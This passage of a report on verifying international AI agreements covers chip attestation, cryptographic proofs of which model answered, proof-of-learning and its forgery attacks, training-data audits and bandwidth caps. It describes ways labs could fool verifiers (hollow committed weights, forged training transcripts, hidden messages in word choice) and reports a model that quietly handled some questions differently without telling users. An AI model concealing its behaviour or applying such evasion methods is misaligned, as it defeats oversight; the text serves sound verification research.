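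She also sets out much of the case against. A cloud company might want to cut corners, but a state that wanted to train a forbidden model could have spies, influence over chip makers and years of physical access. Companies gain little by defending their products against such an opponent. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that current systems are generally impractical for training or running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It concludes that reports from hardware inside an opponent's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to oversee AI models in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

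Attestation still makes cheating harder. A laboratory that wanted to forge reports would have to tamper with its servers or obtain a signing key, and the staff involved could become whistleblowers. These obstacles may deter a company that faces large fines. Attestation protects much less well against a state that can keep the work secret, especially since it could use one stolen key to sign any number of false reports.

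### Sealed boxes and open designs

One remedy is to attest to who controls the machine. Intel has proposed a system in which the operator of a data centre signs a statement that a particular chip is in its custody. A cloud customer could then reject reports from a chip held outside the data centre. The statement would not help much if the laboratory under inspection signed it, so an oversight agreement would need a statement from an inspector who had examined and sealed the server.

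The seal could be an enclosure that blocks physical attacks or at least records them. Researchers are also working on sensors that detect tampering through changes in the hardware's physical properties. The protection would have to begin before the laboratory receives the server, because an attacker could install an interposer during delivery, as De Meulemeester and colleagues warn. Inspectors would need to check the seals regularly, and the laboratory would need assurance that the sensors were not leaking its secrets. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would also put enforcement of agreed rules inside the enclosure.

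Open hardware addresses the risk that the designer has made a mistake or hidden a backdoor. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security components, and some of these designs have reached commercial products. Both laboratories could examine such a design, but they would also have to confirm that the factory built it without changes. Gloria Z says manufacturing is still much harder to inspect than software.

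An open design does not determine who holds the keys. One option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's key from tiny random manufacturing differences, so nobody has to create and install the key. The parties would still need to record which key belongs to which chip. They could do this together at the factory and each sign the list.

Another option is to run the same job on chips from vendors in different countries. If one vendor helped to forge a result, the other chip's result would probably expose it, as long as the job gives comparable results on both. As the Ritual engineer points out, this makes the result more trustworthy but puts secrets at greater risk, because every machine that holds the data is another place it can leak. A laboratory might accept that risk for an auditor's test on a small model, but probably not for the weights of its best model.

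## Can a provider prove which model gave an answer?

An AI service's answer comes with no evidence of which model wrote it. The provider could send the question to a cheaper model when its servers are busy, compress the model more than it advertises, or add hidden instructions. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable at first handled some questions about frontier AI development differently without telling users. After a public outcry, Anthropic had Fable openly hand such questions to another model, Opus 4.8.

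Auditors have a similar problem, because a laboratory could let them test one model and serve the public another. An attested server can identify its model only to people who trust the chip maker, while a cryptographic proof does not require that trust. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference" (inference means running a trained model). Anthropic released one, called FlashProve, in November 2026.

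### The exact claim

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the provider's claim as a formula:

```
y = F(W, x, r)
```

Here y is the answer, x is the prompt, W is the model's weights and F is a fixed procedure for running the model. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the formula also includes a random seed, r, which the provider must not be able to choose. The provider publishes a commitment to W once, and with each answer it supplies a proof that y came from the committed weights.

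The proof does not show what those weights are. If the model is public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the weights. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that if the model is secret, users need somebody they trust to vouch for the commitment. An auditor could do this by demanding proofs during a safety test and then publishing the commitment those proofs matched.

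*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an attack called Hollow-LLM that exploits secret weights. The provider commits to a nominally large model but fills it with zeros or patterns that reduce the computation needed to run it. Every proof is valid because the answers come from the committed weights.

The prompt x also has to include everything the model read. Most services put their own instructions before the user's question, so a proof that covers those hidden instructions is about a different prompt from the one the user wrote. Solberg's verifier therefore needs to see the whole text. In Song's design, the provider instead commits to its hidden instructions along with the weights, so it can keep them secret but can't change them undetected.

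### From a model to a proof

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. The provider therefore has to prove that an enormous number of these sums are correct. The sumcheck method, which dates from 1992, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

For example, let g(a, b) = a + 2ab + 3b, and suppose the provider claims that the four values of g, where a and b are each 0 or 1, add up to 10.

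```
claimed total   g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 10
first line      g(a,0) + g(a,1) = 4a + 3     3 + 7  = 10     at a = 5: 23
second line     g(5,b) = 13b + 5             5 + 18 = 23     at b = 7: 96
final check     g(5,7) = 5 + 70 + 21 = 96
```

The provider first sums g over b only, which leaves the formula 4a + 3. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, then picks a random value for a, here 5. At a = 5 the formula gives 23, so the provider now has to prove that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23. It sends a second formula, this time in b, and the verifier picks b = 7. Only g(5, 7) is then left to check.

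A provider that falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a line different from the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, and Sable draws each random point from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false line almost certainly gives a false value there. The provider then has to defend that false value in the next round, and so on until the last step exposes it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

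In a real proof, the verifier does not have the weights, but the last step needs the value of a formula built from them. The provider supplies this value and proves that it matches the commitment. To make that possible, the provider expands the weights with an error-correcting code and then builds a Merkle tree over the result. The code turns even a small difference between two sets of weights into a difference in many places, so opening a modest number of random places, 153 in each column of Sable's table, is enough to catch a false value.

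A check on the model's last layer ends with a claim about that layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs. The proof therefore works backwards from the answer to the prompt. Some steps, such as exponentials and rounding, are not sums of products, so the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

All of this uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero at some large prime. Sable's prime is close to 2³¹, and the sums in its matrix products stay below 2²⁹. Without this margin, a total that was wrong by exactly the prime would pass every check.

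The provider can produce the proof alone by hashing the messages so far and using the result in place of the verifier's random choices. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider must also mask the values it reveals. Sable leaves out the masking and is meant for models whose weights are already public. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct every weight.

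### How fast are the proofs?

In 2024, zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes. DeepProve, from 2026, was the first system to efficiently prove every token a model generates in reply to a prompt. VerInf worked on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick but needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

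Three faster systems followed in the second half of 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable launched in August with $20 million in funding and what it called alpha results. Attestable has not published its code. FlashProve and Sable appeared in November, both with published code.

| System | Size of model | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 |
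| VerInf | 400 billion | 0.02 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 to 77 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 110 |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 41 to 65 |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Adjusting for that, Solberg finds that FlashProve and Sable take about the same time per parameter per token, roughly a fiftieth of what zkLLM takes. Part of the speedup over zkLLM comes from newer chips.

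### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip with 24 CPU cores. This is an average over a batch. Solberg reports that 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each take 223 seconds, so a user would wait almost four minutes for a proof.

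Each proof is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU or the weights. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the model. Each commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider must replace it because the supply of masking that hides the weights is limited.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a popular serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. As Ticong notes, the comparison is with reading a prompt. The ratio would be smaller if the comparison included generating text, which takes more GPU time per token because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Solberg's comparison for Sable includes 16 generated tokens, and there a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run it covers. At public GPU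 rental prices, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

FlashProve can't yet cover ordinary use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and only mixture-of-experts models, which, like Maverick, use only part of their network for each token. By default, a proof checks a single token of the reply. Anthropic's researchers also tested a mode that checks every token, with no measurable loss of speed, but it uses a looser standard. Even then, a provider can cut a reply short, and the proof will be valid for the shorter reply. Sable's proofs prevent this by covering the rule for when to stop.

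According to Infobae, Anthropic has several uses in mind: outside evaluators could confirm that the public gets the model they tested, a company could detect tampering with its server, and regulators could enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models. For now the code is a research prototype. Anthropic doesn't plan to maintain it and hasn't announced any plan to use it for Claude.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

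The formula y = F(W, x, r) requires that the same inputs always give the same answer. AI services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests it is processing. The differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which word the model chooses, and every later word is then computed from a different text.

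FlashProve and Sable avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The converted model differs slightly from the original. Solberg found that the two would choose the same next word 86.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For FlashProve's version of Maverick, the choices differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

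These small differences add up over a whole reply. If each word had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-word reply would match in full less than once in a thousand times. When Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies generated by conventional software with the integer model's first choices, none matched at every position. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model therefore can't pass the strict check, and a failed check on such a reply isn't evidence of cheating.

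One remedy is for providers to serve the integer model itself. Solberg found that integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so users might not mind the change. Providers might still object to the loss of speed, since Solberg's integer software took 1.30 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt, compared with 0.46 seconds for a fast conventional program.

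FlashProve's looser policy accepts words that rank below the integer model's top-ranked word, up to a set limit. But, as Ticong explains, passing that test doesn't establish how the provider produced the text. A cheaper model that mostly produced plausible words could also pass if the limit were loose enough.

Song, an independent researcher, tried to prove the floating-point calculation directly. His system records the numbers going in and out of each step and checks that each output is within the largest error that honest rounding could cause. Because it checks each step separately, errors don't build up. In tests on five models, it rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks. But in an earlier test, 2,268 of 3,024 rows failed because a default setting in PyTorch, a standard AI library, rounded more coarsely than the rules allowed. The provider would therefore have to declare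 its settings precisely before serving anyone.

### Running the question again

An auditor who has the weights can avoid most of this computation by rerunning a sample of the questions and comparing the answers. This takes only as much computing power as the original answers did. For a secret model, the rerun would have to happen somewhere that both the laboratory and the auditor trusted.

Rounding noise is a problem here too. If an auditor accepts any answer that is close enough, a dishonest provider can exploit that tolerance. For example, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the provider could hide messages in the choice between almost equally likely words, modify its software, or process extra requests in the same batch without reporting them.

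Engineers have tried to remove the noise by making the order of addition the same every time. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause was the changing number of requests in a batch. Its new software gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, another serving program, later cut it to about 34%. Other estimates are as low as 5%.

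Several projects in 2026 reduced the overhead further or extended the method to different chips. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces a fixed order only for requests that need it, such as audits, and runs the rest at full speed. That would not suit surprise inspections, because the provider would have to know in advance which requests an auditor might pick. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software whose matrix multiplications match bit for bit on three generations of NVIDIA chips. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) gets exact matches across different hardware by using whole numbers, as FlashProve does.

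Cankaya instead leaves the provider's software as it is. The order of addition varies with circumstances such as the batch and the type of chip, but it isn't random. If the provider records those circumstances, an auditor can reproduce the rounding errors exactly. Cankaya did this in software for several NVIDIA chips without needing the same hardware. An exact match confirms the provider's setup as well as its model, because different software or an unreported request in the batch would produce different errors. The method fails if the provider's software uses certain operations whose order is random.

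### TOPLOC

TOPLOC is a faster form of recomputation that tolerates noise. While the model generates a reply, the provider records a short fingerprint of the largest values in its final layer. The fingerprint is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,000-token reply needs about 8 kilobytes, compared with 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. The verifier runs the finished reply back through the model and checks whether the values match the fingerprint within a tolerance. A model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, so this can take as little as a hundredth of the original run's time. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

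The company Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in 2025 while training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers around the world ran the model on their own GPUs to produce practice answers, and TOPLOC was the company's only way to check that they had used the right version. Everyone who took part had access to the weights, which rival laboratories would refuse to allow. The volunteers also had little to gain from an elaborate attack, whereas a laboratory might design a model that needs less compute but stays within TOPLOC's tolerance.

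### Opening random parts of the calculation

A verifier without the weights can still check a sample of the work. The provider puts every intermediate number from the run into a Merkle tree and commits to the root. A random draw then selects a few paths through the network from the output back to the input. The provider opens the numbers along those paths, and the verifier checks that each one follows from the ones before it. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

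In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. A provider that swaps the whole model changes almost every number, so checking even a few paths will probably expose it. A small change in one place could easily escape detection. Song describes a system by Lim and Yong that proves five of the 163 blocks in a run of a 70-billion-parameter model, choosing three of the five at random. Those three random picks would have an 87% chance of catching a provider that had falsified half of the blocks, but only about a 2% chance if it had falsified one.

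The draw also needs an outside source of randomness, such as a beacon. If a provider in Lim and Yong's system derived the draw from its own commitment, it would need only 12.5 milliseconds to find a draw that missed the false blocks.

Song's own system selects blocks at random and produces zero-knowledge proofs of them. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof still took about 570 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as the run itself. With the default settings, a provider could also skip almost half of the computation in every reply without failing the check. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take more than six times as many samples.

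### One token in a billion

Checking only a few answers also makes it more practical to use proofs that take a lot of computing power. Suppose a provider serves a trillion tokens a day, and an auditor demands a proof for one token in every billion, or 1,000 proofs a day. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing power as generating it, the proofs use as much as a billion ordinary tokens, or 0.1% of the day's total. If the provider used the wrong model for 1% of its tokens, the auditor would almost certainly catch it on the first day with 1,000 fair draws.

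This calculation leaves out the earlier text in the conversation, which each new token depends on. The provider processes that text once and stores the results, so generating one more token takes little computation. But the verifier has no reason to trust the stored results, so the proof has to cover the whole context. If each selected token comes after 100,000 others, each proof takes 100,000 times as much computation as the calculation assumed, and the 1,000 daily proofs would need a hundred times as much computing power as the entire service.

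The argument is stronger with the overheads of recent systems. If proving takes about 94 times as much computation as ordinary use, proving 1,000 contexts of 100,000 tokens each would take a little under 1% of the day's computing power. No published system has proved a context that long, and the computation per token would probably rise, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. In Sable, proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long as proving four sequences of 4,096.

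Each proof has to cover the whole context, so the auditor should select whole conversations and check every token in the reply. As with other random inspections, the provider has to commit to its replies before the auditor draws the sample, and the auditor should count a missing proof as a failed one.

Another option is for the provider to commit to the stored results as well, so that the proof checks random parts of them instead of redoing the whole context. Song estimates that with this method, a proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model would at most double in size when the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. He has not yet tested the method at that length.

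## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A proof that an answer came from particular weights doesn't show how the developer produced those weights. Many rules that laboratories might agree on, such as a cap on total computation or a ban on certain data, concern training. To check these rules, a verifier needs evidence about a process that may have run for months on thousands of chips.

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software measures the model's error, called the loss, and adjusts every weight to reduce it. Developers routinely save the weights during training as checkpoints. The checkpoints, the data in its original order and the settings are together called a training transcript. Anyone who has the transcript can rerun part of the training and compare the results with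 the saved checkpoints.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a transcript by rerunning only a few segments. They wanted a company to be able to prove that a stolen model was its own, and to check the work of contractors who trained a model for it. The verifier reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next and measures how far the result is from the checkpoint on record. The two rarely match exactly because of rounding noise, so the verifier accepts any distance below a set tolerance. To save work, the verifier checks only the segments in which the model changed most, because a forged transcript would probably contain suspicious jumps.

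A thief who has the final weights but no training transcript would have to fabricate one that ends in those weights. Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much computation as honest training.

Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a thief could forge a transcript with much less computation than training takes. In one method, the thief places false checkpoints along a line that ends at the stolen weights, spaced more closely than the tolerance, then alters the training examples so that training on them hardly changes the weights. When the verifier reruns a segment, the weights therefore stay close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

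In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that a verifier could block this attack by checking shorter segments with a tighter tolerance. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked under many settings. A thief who knows that the verifier will check the largest changes can steer the checks towards segments that will pass. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of deep learning. In particular, nobody knows whether having the final weights makes it easier to find another valid path to them.

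### Snapshots from the chips

A laboratory hiding a forbidden training run is harder to guard against than someone who steals a model, because it has the true training transcript and may be willing to spend more on forging a false one than it spent on the training.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore proposes getting some of the evidence from the chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work and record a hash of the model weights held in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the laboratory could swap in harmless weights just before each hash was taken. The laboratory would also keep a transcript of every training run. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the laboratory would have to produce a transcript that leads to the weights with that hash.

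One chip usually holds only part of a large model, but even that part contains millions of weights. Shavit thinks it plausible that a laboratory would find it very hard to construct a false training transcript that led to exactly those weights. The laboratory can also commit to its data and settings before the run, when it cannot yet know what weights a snapshot will record.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and uses 314 of them for a year to carry out about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 314 chips will have at least one from the past month. The chance of finding a relevant snapshot in 771 inspections spread over the year is

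```
1 − (1 − 0.00314 × 0.95)^771 = 90%
```

Shavit estimated that inspectors could search for runs of this size across ten million more powerful chips worldwide with about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

These figures assume that a registry lists every chip, that the chips run only approved firmware, and that inspectors can detect physical tampering. To protect trade secrets, the laboratory would load its transcripts onto an isolated cluster that both sides trusted, and the inspectors would see only the results of the checks. Shavit did not solve the main technical problem, which is how to efficiently tell a true transcript from a good forgery. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such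 as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Testing what a model remembers

Proving how a model was trained is an unsolved problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that convinces a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. Rerunning the entire training process would be one such protocol, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

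A test that needs less computation relies on a model fitting recent training examples slightly better than older ones. The test calculates a memorization score by subtracting the model's loss on an example from its average loss on unseen text. If the loss is 2.8 on the example and 3.0 on unseen text, the score is 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the average score for a batch was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it. If a laboratory invents a checkpoint or lies about which data came before it, this peak should be missing.

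The same scores limit how much of the declared data a laboratory could have skipped. Suppose a cut-off is chosen so that 10% of unseen examples fall below it in how much their score rises between two checkpoints. Skipped examples should behave like unseen ones, so 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 2% of the declared examples do, then at most a fifth of the declared examples can have been skipped, because 10% of any larger share would be more than 2% of the total.

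A laboratory might still search for a different dataset that leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues make this harder by requiring the laboratory to fix the random seed and the order of the data in advance. Their methods detected every published attack on proof-of-learning that works at scale, and could add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

They describe these methods as heuristics without a proof of security. The verifier has to see the data and the weights, and will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples. This is a serious limit if a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor.

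### Replaying fine-tuning in pieces

A TEE can keep the weights hidden during a check, but large models don't fit in one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see.

AFTune divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During the run, the company hashes the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the hashes to the customer. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and a TEE recalculates them one at a time. Each block starts from the numbers the previous one produced, so the company can't falsify a block without causing a mismatch somewhere.

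The customer should choose which blocks to check only after the run, because a company that sees checks in progress may learn which blocks tend to be checked. AFTune made training 11% to 28% slower for Qwen3-14B and 18% to 36% slower for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the size of the blocks. Jin, Zhang and colleagues assume that the TEE is secure, but a laboratory with physical access to the machine could undermine that security.

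### A zero-knowledge design for a large training run

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the weights without a TEE, but they take far more computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving a single training step for a model with only 125 million parameters took about 15 minutes. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang propose combining sampled proofs with evidence from the network, and they think this design could work for models thousands of times larger.

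Before training, the laboratory publishes a commitment to its dataset, its initial weights and a precise description of the model and training procedure. The description stays secret. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the laboratory has to run one training step on them and prove that it followed the description. The laboratory can't prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will choose.

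During the run, the laboratory computes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step and publishes them in a hash chain. The laboratory writes this whole record and could invent a run, so the design also uses network taps. When a model is spread over many servers, they constantly exchange results. A tap owned by the auditor hashes this traffic, and the laboratory's record has to match it. A cheaper version uses a network card that attests to its own software, but a powerful opponent could compromise it more easily.

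The auditor then signs the end of the record to freeze it. The random seed that determines which parts to check stays sealed until the auditor has signed.

For each selected step, the laboratory loads the stored weights and repeats the calculation on its GPUs. It then proves that the results match both the frozen record and the network traffic. The proof follows the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, so the laboratory does not have to convert its model to whole numbers. The proof stays manageable because it checks only 4,605 randomly chosen entries in the result of each matrix multiplication. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 10²⁰. If only 0.1% are false, that chance rises to about 1%.

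The laboratory can also commit to a limit on total computation, and each proof then includes a running total. If it secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of exposing it. Extra steps would show up in the network traffic.

### What the design would cost

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a laboratory training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) on a $100 million budget would have an overhead of roughly 2% to 10%, mostly from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81,000 terabytes. To check an older step without storing everything, the laboratory would have to recreate it from an earlier checkpoint.

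They suggest a mixture of checks for such a run:

| What the proof covers | Number of checks | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, in one direction | 500 | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A whole step | 10 | 7 hours | $14,000 |

The total is about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the budget. By comparison, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

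Most of the difference comes from proving much less. At $14,000 a step, proofs for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget. Even those proofs would check only a sample of the numbers, and checking every number would take about a hundred thousand times as much work. The low-priced approach therefore has a good chance of catching widespread cheating, but it does not prove the entire run. If a laboratory falsified 1% of its steps, ten whole-step checks would have a 10% chance of including a false step. The smaller checks would land on many false steps, but each would detect the cheating only if it covered the falsified part.

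Nobody has built the full system. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a full language model, and the researchers write that a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol.

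The overhead of fixed-order arithmetic is also uncertain. Peigné and colleagues measured it for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Larger runs often split each layer between GPUs, and the settings that make this exactly repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers hope to avoid that loss with custom software. They also expect hardware faults to corrupt a few hundred calculations in a large run, and an auditor would have to distinguish those errors from cheating.

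The design covers only the first and largest stage of training, and only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, runs spread over several data centres, or reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored outputs. Peigné and colleagues say mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important for the most capable systems, so a proof of concept limited to the current design could leave out much of what would need to be checked under an agreement. The network taps also do not capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

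### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verification takes much less computation when a second party has run the same training. In *Verde*, Arun and colleagues at the company Gensyn describe a system in which a customer gives the same job to two or more contractors. If their results match, the customer accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power can work out who is wrong.

Suppose two contractors start from the same weights but report different weights after 8,000 training steps. Each sends the referee hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. They rerun those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. One more round narrows it to a single step. In total, each contractor repeats less than 6% of the training.

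Next, the contractors list every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about the inputs, a Merkle proof or the record of the previous operation shows who is right. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee performs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

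The result is correct as long as at least one contractor is honest. If all of them collude on the same false result, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it. Honest contractors must get exactly the same result on different hardware, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order in which numbers are added. It made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model 67% slower on an A100 chip. Two contractors therefore use a little over three times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. The software worked only on single GPUs and with 32-bit arithmetic, which is far from how laboratories train large models.

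Two rival laboratories could not use Verde directly, because each would have to give the other its data and model. But an inspector could use Verde's narrowing method on a trusted cluster. If rerunning a segment of training gave a different result from the laboratory's record, the inspector and the laboratory could trace the disagreement to one operation.

### Training among strangers

In ledger-coordinated training, participants who don't know each other build a model together over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of March 2026. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. It used Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own currency for AI work.

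Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps at a time, normally on at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, and uploaded a compressed summary of how the weights had changed. A validator chose up to 20 of these updates, and everyone applied the average to their own copy. The updates went through ordinary cloud storage, while the blockchain kept track of the participants and their rewards.

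The validator chose the updates using a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had tested on a smaller model (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). Gauntlet applies a participant's update to the model and checks whether the loss on a small batch of text goes down. It also compares the improvement on the data assigned to that participant with the improvement on other data, because an update copied from another participant should do no better on the copier's assigned data than on the rest. Quicker checks catch updates that are late, in the wrong format or based on an outdated copy of the model. The system also rescales unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

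At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on almost twice as much text in its own data centres. Gauntlet's checks were therefore good enough for a large training run to succeed with unvetted participants.

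However, Gauntlet tests whether an update is useful, not how the participant produced it. Participants may use extra data or different settings, and the system rewards them if the model improves. An update that planted a backdoor could also reduce the loss and pass. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that one bad update could do damage before the system excludes its sender. It also says that, for simplicity, the validator with the most currency at stake chose the contributors and supplied the official checkpoints, so participants still had to trust that validator.

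## Can anyone prove that no other training took place?

Proving how one model was trained does not show whether the developer also trained another that it never disclosed. The two rival laboratories are mainly concerned with undisclosed models, because each has to show that it did no other training.

No single document can show that a laboratory did no other training. The laboratory has to account for every computer that could have done forbidden training. If 99 of its 100 buildings pass every check, that training may still be going on in the last one.

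A laboratory could hide training by running it on declared chips, which the verifier knows about, and reporting a harmless job instead, or by running it on chips that it never disclosed. Cryptography helps with declared chips because a verifier can attach devices to them, demand data and check the answers. Cryptography alone cannot detect training on undeclared chips, because they sign no reports and receive no challenges that they could fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to commit to all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, but it excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

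### Limits on traffic between racks

Most proposals for declared chips try to establish the narrower claim that a data centre runs only inference. Companies could then keep serving customers during a pause in training.

The simplest method is to limit the data that travels between racks, the cabinets that each hold dozens of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model learn from different examples. After every step they have to exchange gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. In inference, each copy answers its own requests and doesn't need data from the others.

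*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. During training, a copy that sends and receives that much in every ten-second step needs about 260 gigabytes a second. A rack of 72 GPUs serving customers needs only 1.4 megabytes a second if each GPU produces 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token.

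A verifier could set a cap between these two rates. Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second and a laboratory secretly trains a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a full update is one terabyte. A training step that normally takes ten seconds would then need about 28 hours just to send the update.

| Traffic allowed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes a second, roughly what large-scale training needs | 10 seconds |
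| 125 megabytes a second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario built around a deal between the United States and China, goes further and removes the fast network that racks use to exchange gradients. The racks would keep a second network for prompts and answers, and its traffic would still need a cap.

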